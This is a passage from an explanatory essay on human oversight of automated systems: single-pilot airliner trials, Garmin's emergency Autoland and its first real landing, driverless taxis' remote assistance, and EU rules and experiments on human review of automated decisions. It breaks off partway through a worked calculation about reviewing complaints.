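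If only one in 157,000 of these interventions had saved an aircraft, pilots would have prevented as many accidents as human error contributed to. That is a small share, and the four flights described above suggest that at least some interventions do save aircraft. But nobody has measured the actual share, so the figures cannot show whether pilots prevented more accidents than human error contributed to, or how many more.

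The same numbers give a rough upper limit for *w* in the earlier comparison, the number of aircraft per million that pilots wreck and a computer would have landed safely. The 310 accidents in 244 million flights come to about 1.3 per million. If the 80 per cent figure holds, *w* is probably lower, because some of the mistakes were not made by pilots and some of the accidents began with a failure that a computer might not have handled either. Pilots therefore make flying safer if, in every million flights, they save more than about 1.3 that a computer alone would lose. That seems very likely with the autopilots of 2009, which could not decide to land on a river. It is much less certain for an aircraft designed to fly without a crew, because its computers would handle many of the malfunctions that pilots handle now.

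The inputs are also weak. Holbrook and Null support the 80 per cent figure with sources from 2000 and 2003, one of them a magazine article about US Navy accidents, and apply it to airline flights between 2007 and 2016. The 20 per cent figure comes from the flights that observers happened to join. No newer count seems to have replaced it, since Holbrook and Null were still using the 2013 study ten years later, and the union was using it a year after that.

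### Crews who met the same fault

A better way to measure how often crews succeed is to compare the outcomes of many flights with the same fault. After Air France 447, French investigators studied 13 earlier flights on which similar Airbuses had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude. In every case the crew kept control, usually staying within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude. Including Air France 447, 13 of 14 crews succeeded.

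Even if these 14 flights were a random sample, they are so few that the true share of crews who fail could be anywhere between about one in 550 and one in three. They were not a random sample, because a crash always enters the records and an uneventful recovery may not. The observed rate of one in 14 therefore probably overstates how often crews fail. It is still far higher than the one failure in 10,000 that the old British safety target would allow a pilot who takes over from a fail-passive landing system.

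The Amsterdam fault shows how large the gap in the records can be. The Dutch Safety Board compared airlines' flight data with their pilots' reports and found that altimeters had given false readings several times as often as pilots had reported them. Turkish Airlines crews filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters, although the recorders had stored the faults.

Airlines could therefore search their recordings for every flight with a particular fault, however it ended, and count the crews who handled it well. To find out how many of those flights needed rescuing, engineers could re-fly each one in a simulator from the moment the fault appeared, with nobody touching the controls. This would work less well for something like the Qantas engine failure, which may never happen the same way twice.

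## Removing pilots and drivers, 2018 to 2026

Nobody has counted how many flights would crash without a crew, but several companies have tried to manage with fewer people. Airbus wants one pilot to be able to fly an airliner alone while the other rests. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft instruments, sells a system that lands a small aircraft when nobody on board can. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with no driver. In each case, something else has to do the absent person's work, including tasks that no manual lists.

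### The case for one pilot in cruise

European rules require two pilots on every airliner. On the longest flights, some airlines add a third so the pilots can take turns resting. Under "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots would share the take-off, climb, descent and landing, but during the cruise one would rest outside the cockpit while the other flew alone. These flights would no longer need the third pilot.

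In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2022), the manufacturers' international association, ICCAIA, argued to the International Civil Aviation Organization that automation, together with new procedures, training and cockpit design, could allow one pilot to handle the quieter parts of the cruise. Its reasons were that each generation of airliner has been more automated than the last, that the newest have fewer fatal accidents, and that automation reduces pilots' workload. Airbus adds that pilots could balance work and rest better on long flights, according to The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*. An industry source quoted in Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) said an A350 for such flights would have more automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that keeps working in more circumstances.

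The airliners in the accident record had two pilots, so the record shows that automation and two pilots together are very safe, but not how much of that safety would remain with one pilot.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, says aircraft carry at least two pilots for the same reason they carry at least two engines and hydraulic systems, which is that one can fail. It calls the plan commercial. The international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) say the concept is immature and unproven. The unions have jobs to protect and the manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so neither side's confidence is worth much without evidence.

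Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of aircraft that could fly this way. EASA then commissioned a study, which the Dutch and German aerospace research centres carried out with partners.

### The A350 trials of September 2024

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes trials with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain was always the resting pilot, and the other pilot flew alone. Because people think poorly just after waking (sleep inertia), a captain called back early had to wait 15 minutes from the call before touching the controls or joining in decisions.

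Each crew flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called the cockpit four times in 35 minutes, reporting first that the passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally in critical condition. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely place to land. The procedure did not specify when the lone pilot should call the captain.

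On a flight from Munich to San Francisco, one of the two hydraulic systems overheated over the North Atlantic. The procedure for this failure was clear, and every lone pilot called the captain back. As the captain sat down, the other system began to lose fluid. The aircraft could still fly on an electrical backup, but it needed more runway to stop, and neither Iceland nor Britain had ideal weather.

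The pilots rated their own mental workload from 0 to 10 and answered questions that gave a score for how well they understood the situation, from 4 to 70. The table gives the median ratings:

| | Sick passenger | Hydraulic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Workload of the lone pilot | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Workload of the same pilot after the captain rejoined | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Understanding, lone pilot | 39.0 | 32.8 |
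| Understanding, captain during the 15-minute wait | 49.6 | 46.9 |
| Captains who broke the 15-minute rule | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Most lone pilots coped with the sick passenger. The hydraulic failures were harder, and two of the nine pilots gave their workload the maximum rating while alone. The autopilot kept working throughout, and one pilot said it would have been really hard to fly by hand while also dealing with the failures. Others thought the same failures would have been much worse in an older Airbus.

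The captains seem to have caught up quickly, because the A350's screens could list every fault and its consequences. But a self-rating also reflects confidence, and a captain who has just walked in may feel well informed because the complications are not yet apparent.

The trials also showed what a second person catches. One lone pilot turned towards Lisbon without noticing that its airport had closed, and realised this only while explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic warning, and noticed because this set off another warning. In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose an airport without waiting for the captain, and the crew later changed that choice in four of the eight.

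However, a second pilot did not catch everything. Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although it was still available. This calculation ruled out every nearby runway and left them with London, about an hour further away, despite a warning to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether these crews had forgotten the reversers or left them out to gain a safety margin.

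The 15-minute rule caused trouble whether or not the crew obeyed it. One lone pilot flew on towards Iceland, away from Britain's airports, while waiting for the captain. At 480 knots, an airliner covers 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes. Captains who broke the rule often helped with calculations, which reduced the lone pilot's workload. But they were wide awake because they had spent their "rest" in a briefing room or coffee bar. A captain who had really been asleep might feel just as ready but make worse decisions.

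The trials had no comparison group of crews who met the same events with both pilots in the cockpit from the start, so they cannot show how many of the mistakes came from flying alone. Nine crews are also too few to measure how often rare errors occur. The researchers say they were looking for possible dangers, not estimating how likely each one was.

### What the second pilot does in a quiet cockpit

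Neither pilot has much to do for most of a cruise, so the second can look unnecessary. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) reviewed the events a crew might face and asked what would replace the second pilot in each. Two tasks came up repeatedly: noticing that the other pilot is unwell and checking what the other pilot does.

A companion volume, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025), cites a rate for medical incapacitation in flight of 0.45 per 10 million flight hours, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Suppose that losing the lone pilot would destroy the aircraft unless some backup detected it and woke the other pilot. To keep the risk below the usual limit for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, the backup would have to satisfy

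4.5 × 10⁻⁸ × (probability that the backup fails) ≤ 10⁻⁹

The alarm could therefore fail about once in 45 times, which is not a demanding standard for detecting a pilot slumped in the seat.

Partial incapacitation is much harder to deal with. In a survey of European pilots for the same project, respondents reported noticing a colleague in this state about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, some 44,000 times as often as complete incapacitation. The figure probably includes tiredness, and it depends on who chose to answer and what they remembered. Most of these episodes must have been harmless. But a confused pilot may keep pressing buttons, and an alarm triggered by inactivity would then not go off.

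Crew members can notice a colleague's incapacitation because they sit next to each other. In a 1971 experiment, pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cameras can measure how long the eyes stay closed, but sunglasses and changing light may prevent this. Pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to the body. A member of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but would often be too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

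In American accident records from 1980 to 1989, pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all of them on flights with one pilot. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between having one pilot and two, because a lone pilot who recovers may never report the episode. But the 51 safe landings alone suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that the second pilot fails less than about 6 per cent of the time.

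Checking is harder to replace because it covers almost everything a pilot does. A computer could confirm that the pilot is shutting down the engine that is on fire, but it could not check every decision, such as whether to continue a flight with a sick passenger. An ordinary conversation revealed the Lisbon mistake, and the researchers knew of no equipment or procedure that would replace such checks.

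The resting pilot also has to be fit to fly on returning to the cockpit. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, more than twice as long as the trials allowed for it. Another of the project's experiments, in an A320 simulator, found that sleep inertia made no difference to how crews handled an engine fire, but the resting pilot had already been woken for another reason and was back in the cockpit when the fire began. In the same experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

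If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask before no longer being able to act usefully. Toilet breaks would also be a problem, because the lone pilot might be on duty for two and a half hours and healthy pilots go on average a little more than every two hours.

Airlines already permit something similar under European guidance, which lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to recover while the other flies. Supporters can reasonably say that the longer rests would extend an accepted practice, but a pilot napping in the next seat is much easier to wake than one resting elsewhere, and nobody schedules crews on the assumption that the nap will happen. Pilots in the trials worried that airlines would count on the longer rests when scheduling crews. Calling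 the captain back might then leave the crew without enough legal duty time to reach the destination, so a lone pilot would have a strong reason not to call.

### Equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated"

EASA announced the outcome in June 2025, saying that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. This is a narrower claim than saying that one pilot is less safe, partly because the researchers had too little information about the aircraft they were assessing. The manufacturers told them that the new aircraft would monitor the pilot, but not how, or how well the equipment detected incapacitation. They also gave no details of the systems that would help a returning pilot catch up. The researchers wrote repeatedly that they could not estimate how effective these would be.

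A company that wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement works. EASA could hardly give credit for equipment that nobody had described, even though a manufacturer may have good commercial reasons for secrecy and its equipment may be better than anything the researchers found.

The study also found little economic benefit, assuming that the limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are. An airline would gain some rest for its pilots but would have to pay for new equipment and training. The large saving would come from flying long routes without a third pilot, which would probably require regulators to relax the limits on working hours. Pilots in the trials worried most about that change.

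EASA has left the matter open. It wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the pilots' alertness and guards against security threats, and to prove it first on flights with two pilots. Gilbert notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency had signalled this plan in January 2025, before the study ended. Starting with two pilots makes sense because if the equipment fails to detect that one pilot is ill, the other can take over and the airline can record the failure. But such events are so rare that collecting enough of them could take many years.

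### How Garmin's emergency landing system works

In October 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with nobody responding on the radio. It crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that this accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland.

A pilot or passenger can start the system by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for too long, or after a loss of pressure has triggered an automatic descent. The sequence is then as follows:

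1. The autopilot and autothrottle hold the aircraft level at a steady speed, or climb if there is high ground nearby.
2. The computer chooses an airport. It takes account of fixed facts, such as the size of the runway, and of wind and rain, which it receives by data link.
3. It flies there and broadcasts its position and intentions on the emergency frequency and the airport's own frequency. A touchscreen lets passengers talk to a controller without going near the flight controls.
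4. Near the airport it lowers the flaps and wheels. It then lands, keeps to the centreline, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

The system cannot break off a landing, even if a vehicle drives onto the runway at the last moment.

An airliner's Category III landing system has two or three of each critical component and uses specially equipped runways. Garmin considered this too expensive for small aircraft, which also use many airports without such equipment. It persuaded the FAA and EASA to accept lower reliability because its own system was for use only when the pilot could no longer fly. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has said which requirements were relaxed.

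The reasoning is sound for that purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that passengers left without a pilot would crash 90 times in 100, and that the system would crash once in 100. If a healthy crew would crash the same aircraft only once in 10,000 such flights, letting the system land instead would make a crash 100 times as likely. The approval therefore depends on the pilot being unable to fly, and the flight manual limits the system to emergencies in which a pilot is incapacitated.

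### The landing in Colorado, 20 December 2025

The first real use did not fit that assumption. A Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. According to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, it suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems took over as designed, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

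On the way, Autoland repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although both pilots were conscious. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes one broadcast that gave the runway and said the plane would land in 19 minutes. The tower told other pilots that the King Air had no working radio, and cleared it to land on any runway in case someone could hear.

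The false announcement came from a gap in the specification. The designers had planned for an incapacitated pilot but not for a healthy crew, so the software treated every activation as an incapacitation. Most examples of an incomplete specification instead involve some feature of the outside world, such as the moon over Greenland.

The operator says the pilots chose not to intervene. They were in cloud, over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The system was also "binary (all-or-nothing)", so they could not take back the radio and still have its help with navigation. The operator says the pilots watched the system throughout and were ready to fly by hand.

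Other evidence supports parts of this account. A pilot who had just taken off nearby told AIN that someone used the emergency frequency to report a loss of pressure, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask. Another pilot recorded a crew member saying that they could use only that frequency. The FAA's statement, which AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* prints in full, confirms the system's activation, the landing and a loss of contact with air traffic control. It does not mention cabin pressure or the crew's decision. The explanation for leaving the system on therefore depends on the account of the operator, which had an interest in showing that its crew acted properly.

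It is also unclear whether the crew chose well. A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* argued that the aircraft flew for about ten minutes at 18,000 feet over the mountains without cabin pressure, when a turn to the west would have taken it over lower ground and allowed a faster descent. This is one person's reading of the flight track, but it identifies a weakness, since the system seems to have chosen a route for an aircraft without a pilot rather than for one that needed to descend quickly.

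The pilots were supervising a system that nobody had designed to be supervised. The Air Current found that the flight manual supplement describes the system only in outline and does not mention that it cannot go around, so a crew waiting to see whether it would abandon a bad approach might have waited too long. The crew of the first 737 MAX to crash likewise had no information about the software they had to override. Garmin now says it is learning from the event, and the FAA says it may update training and procedures.

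The landing is good evidence that the system can choose an airport and land there outside a test. It does not show that Autoland saved anyone, because two conscious pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves. Stronger evidence would come from a flight like one in 2024, when the only pilot of another King Air died of a cardiac arrest. AIN's *NTSB: Passenger Safely Lands King Air C90A after Pilot's Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports that a passenger landed it. Most passengers could not do that, and Autoland is meant for them.

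By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counted only one recorded use in a real emergency. One success in one attempt is almost no evidence about the failure rate, so confidence in the system still depends on Garmin's tests, which began in 2014. Regulators continue to approve it for more aircraft. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that both the FAA and EASA approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO in September.

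### Driverless taxis and their crash record

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a taxi can usually stop when its computer cannot handle a situation. After the 2018 Tempe crash, in which a test operator failed to catch the car's error, Waymo and others removed the person from the driver's seat.

Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, with about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, had found similar reductions over the first 56.7 million miles, including 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

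The comparison has some weaknesses. Waymo's cars are newer than the average car and better maintained. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many go unreported. These problems could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it, especially for serious injuries, which are harder to leave unreported.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so people driving 127 million miles would have been involved in about one and a half. By the earlier rule for testing without a failure, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars did better than that average. A large fleet could realistically drive that far, but an aircraft designer could not realistically test for long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure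 in a billion hours.

Pulling over to stop is not always safe, however. In October 2023 a car driven by a person struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software required after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Almost any driver would have known not to move the car. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

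### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis still depend on people. When a Waymo car cannot reliably determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and answers. The worker does not steer or brake. The crash figures therefore reflect the combined work of the cars' computers and remote staff.

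This arrangement avoids much of what makes supervision difficult. The operator in Tempe had to watch for hours and then react within seconds. A remote assistant does not have to watch continuously, because the car sends a request when it needs help and can usually wait for a response. But the software has to detect that the car needs help, and it may not send a request if it wrongly classifies an illegal manoeuvre as legal. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia.

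Remote assistance also makes it possible for a few people to serve many cars. Suppose that a company has 1,000 cars, and that each asks for help once every two hours and needs 30 seconds of someone's time. The average number of staff who are busy is

1,000 × 30 seconds ÷ 7,200 seconds ≈ 4.2

Requests come at irregular times, so the company needs some spare staff. If the requests are independent, ten people would be enough about 99 per cent of the time.

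Now suppose that something affects the whole city and every car asks within the same ten minutes. The number of staff needed to keep up is

1,000 × 30 seconds ÷ 600 seconds = 50

If only ten people were on duty, they would take 50 minutes to clear the requests. Many of the waiting cars would be stopped in the road.

On 20 December 2025, the same day as the Colorado landing, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a junction with dark lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

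The cars' rule for dark signals was correct, but the arrangements for help worked for a few dark signals and not for thousands. This mistake resembles multiplying the failure probabilities of two computers that run the same software, as if they failed independently, because a city-wide event makes many cars request help at once.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It decided to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This was probably a better remedy than keeping 50 people on duty for a rare event. But it also removes a check, so if the cars ever make a mistake at a dark junction, fewer people will be able to notice.

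The same problem could arise in aviation. Plans for flying with fewer pilots often include help from the ground, where one person might support several aircraft. On most days few crews would need help, but a volcanic ash cloud or widespread interference with satellite navigation could make many of them call within minutes. An airliner cannot stop in the air while its crew waits for an answer.

### Where aviation regulators stand in late 2026

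Garmin's system follows fixed rules, so it should respond the same way under the same conditions. Software that learns from data is harder to approve, because no engineer has written out the rule it follows. EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 gives manufacturers an idea of what evidence the agency would expect for such software, but it does not mean that the agency is ready to let the software fly an airliner.

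For large passenger aircraft, EASA still requires any operation with one pilot in cruise to be at least as safe as today's operations. It lists what this would take, including help with decisions, a way to cope if the pilot is incapacitated, effective fatigue management and protection against security threats. The study published in 2025 found that several of these were missing or unproven. An AI model that could diagnose faults its designers had not listed might help with decisions, but it would not address the risk of the pilot falling asleep.

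The FAA is also moving slowly. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends starting with uses where a mistake would do little harm and extending AI to more critical ones as experience grows. It distinguishes software that finishes learning before it enters service from software that keeps learning in use, which may change after engineers have tested it. American rules, like European ones, still require at least two pilots on airliners.

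EASA's scale of AI levels also applies to air traffic control. One of the agency's examples is a program that learns from past flights how quickly aircraft climb and descend. It helps a controller predict whether two aircraft will come too close, and the controller decides what to do. A program that issued the instructions itself would need much stronger evidence that it was safe. The missing visual warning at Überlingen is a good reason to give controllers better warnings, but it does not justify replacing them, because they also deal with blocked runways, sick passengers and aircraft that wrongly announce that their pilots are incapacitated.

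## Human review of automated decisions, 2016 to 2026

Computers also help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare benefit. European lawmakers have tried to limit the harm from mistakes partly by requiring that a person be able to step in, as a pilot can. But people who review files in an office work under very different conditions from pilots, and experiments suggest that reviewers often miss the computer's mistakes.

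### How the idea reached the law

The early rules of data protection law were based on the belief that a machine alone should not judge a person, rather than on aviation practice. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on a computer profile, and an EU directive of 1995 applied a similar principle to other important decisions. The EU kept the principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016.

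The safety argument for human review came later, partly from debates about weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Writers on AI have since applied it to medicine, courts and cars, though it still has no agreed definition.

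Regulators now justify human reviewers much as engineers justify pilots. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that designers assume conditions that may not hold, and that human judgement becomes essential when they do not. One of its examples is software that checks benefit claims. A claimant's income records may contradict their declared income, or a claimant may be in hardship without documents to prove it.

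Ideally, the software would pass an unusual claim to an official, but the European Data Protection Supervisor warns that many systems cannot detect cases they are unable to handle. The official may then have to find the unusual claim among thousands of ordinary ones.

### What Article 22 and Article 14 require

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

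The article does not describe how the reviewer should work, so regulators have supplied some of the detail. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator issued guidance in July 2025 that reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that has an official approve every score can argue that a person made the decision and the article does not apply. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

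Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes into more detail. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the company that supplies the system to enable the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
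- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system in a safe state

Another article of the AI Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not require anyone to show that the overseers catch mistakes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) similarly finds that both laws neglect the quality of oversight. The duty on automation bias is especially weak, because even teaching people about the bias only partly reduced it in the earlier experiments.

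Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published a regulation postponing it, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the new date for systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives 2 August 2028. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management, so suppliers still have no official standard for human oversight.

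American policy is moving in a similar direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default answer in both the White House's AI policy framework and new state laws.

### What the reviewer can see

A pilot near the ground can often check an instrument against the runway, but a benefits officer may see only a score and the records the software used to calculate it. If a record is wrong, an officer with no other source of information is likely to make the same mistake as the software.

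Pilots also find out quickly whether they were right to step in. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a wrongly approved benefit claim may be discovered only months later, if at all. Reviewers therefore learn little from experience, and their employers have trouble counting their mistakes.

Some errors are invisible in any single file. If software rejects women slightly more often than equally qualified men, each rejection may still look reasonable, because the applicant had some weakness that could justify it. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions, which a statistician can do more easily than a reviewer reading one file at a time.

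Office reviewers have two advantages over pilots. They normally have far more time than a pilot close to the ground, so they can put a file aside and telephone the claimant. Their organisation can also often reverse a wrong decision later, although a family whose benefit arrives three months late may already have lost its home.

Employers can easily waste the advantages of human review. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers had the formal power to override the computer, as a pilot does, but many could not use it. The EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change a classification. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

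### Whether such decisions have a loop

Wilson and colleagues argue that "human in the loop" is a misleading term for human review of automated decisions. In a control loop, an action changes the information that guides it, as when lowering an aircraft's nose changes the altimeter reading. A loan decision draws on information from many sources, and its outcome does not normally feed back to any of them. Refusing a loan, for example, does not correct the credit record behind the refusal.

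Wilson and colleagues find a real loop in systems that learn from people's corrections. But designers build these loops to improve the software, and they do not protect the person whose application the software is currently judging. Wilson and colleagues therefore advise readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether anyone has evidence of it. They call it "humanwashing" when a company advertises a human who has no evident effect.

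Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a token human reviewer may deprive people of its protection. The regulation's other rules, such as those on accuracy and access to one's data, apply whether or not a person took part in the decision, so it is an overstatement to suggest that such cases have no GDPR protection at all.

One reply is that review can work without a loop. A proofreader catches misprints without being part of a control loop. If an official must agree before a loan is refused, the official's judgement can change the outcome. An organisation can also build a slower loop by recording successful appeals, looking for a common cause and correcting the software, so that its mistakes feed back into later decisions. Thompson's billing company could repair its rule this way.

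This reply supports human review as a possible safeguard, and Wilson and colleagues accept that people and machines can work well together. It does not show that a particular reviewer has any effect, which has to be measured.

### What the studies found

In research first posted in 2021, the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice or require meaningful human involvement. Green concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may even do harm, because an agency can use a flawed algorithm and point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. Green (2021) wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain democratic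 approval before using one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of more than 100 experiments. For each experiment, it compares people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an average result from the combination would beat only about 41 per cent of results from the better performer alone.

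Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI was better. A reviewer may therefore help when an organisation introduces weak software, but make results worse after several upgrades.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, and used AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

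The main limitation of these results is that they average tasks ranging from writing to diagnosis and provide little evidence of how often people catch a rare, serious error. Experiments that measured the AI alone may also differ from those that did not. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores slightly overstates its performance, because part of its lead may be luck.

They also complicate Green's proposal. An agency that cannot show that its reviewers are effective might have to return to officials working without a computer, and on average people did worse without one. Whether this would harm claimants depends on how well the agency's own software and officials perform. The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) suggested a more limited test in a policy brief. If trials find that human oversight fails to prevent harm or makes it worse, nobody should rely on that oversight.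 The organisation could then improve the software, use it for simpler cases or stop using it.

Discrimination is a particular worry in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or an ordinary one that discriminated. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI discriminated.

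The reviewers rejected nearly half of the advice, so they were clearly not just rubber-stamping it, but they did not reject the discriminatory advice more often. In a summary of the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. An employer worried about bias should therefore probably start by testing and correcting the software, and not expect reviewers to filter the bias out.

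An automated suggestion can mislead reviewers even when they have independent information. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. They could examine the images themselves, but their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

### A reviewer who makes almost no difference

A small calculation shows how a competent reviewer can fail to improve decisions. Suppose that a computer makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 1 per cent of the 980 correct ones. The number of wrong decisions afterwards is

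20 × 0.5 + 980 × 0.01 = 10 + 9.8 = 19.8

The reviewer has corrected ten mistakes and added nearly ten new ones. This is the earlier comparison for pilots, *u* × *s* > *w*, applied to an office. For the same reviewer, the result depends heavily on how good the computer is:

| Wrong before review | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
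| 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the bottom row, a reviewer who accepts 99 per cent of correct decisions makes the outcome more than five times as bad. This may help explain why people improved the results of weak AI and worsened those of strong AI in the 2024 meta-analysis. In practice, reviewers may overturn fewer decisions as they come to trust the computer, but they would then probably catch fewer of its mistakes.

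The calculation gives all mistakes equal weight. If the ten corrected mistakes would each have left a family without an income, and the ten new ones each cost an agency £50, the review is well worth having, but it does harm if the consequences are reversed.

Reviewing fewer decisions can also work better. Suppose that 100 people complain, including 15 of the 20 who received a wrong decision. If the same reviewer looks only at those 100 files, the number left wrong is

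20 − 7.5 + 0.85 ≈ 13.4

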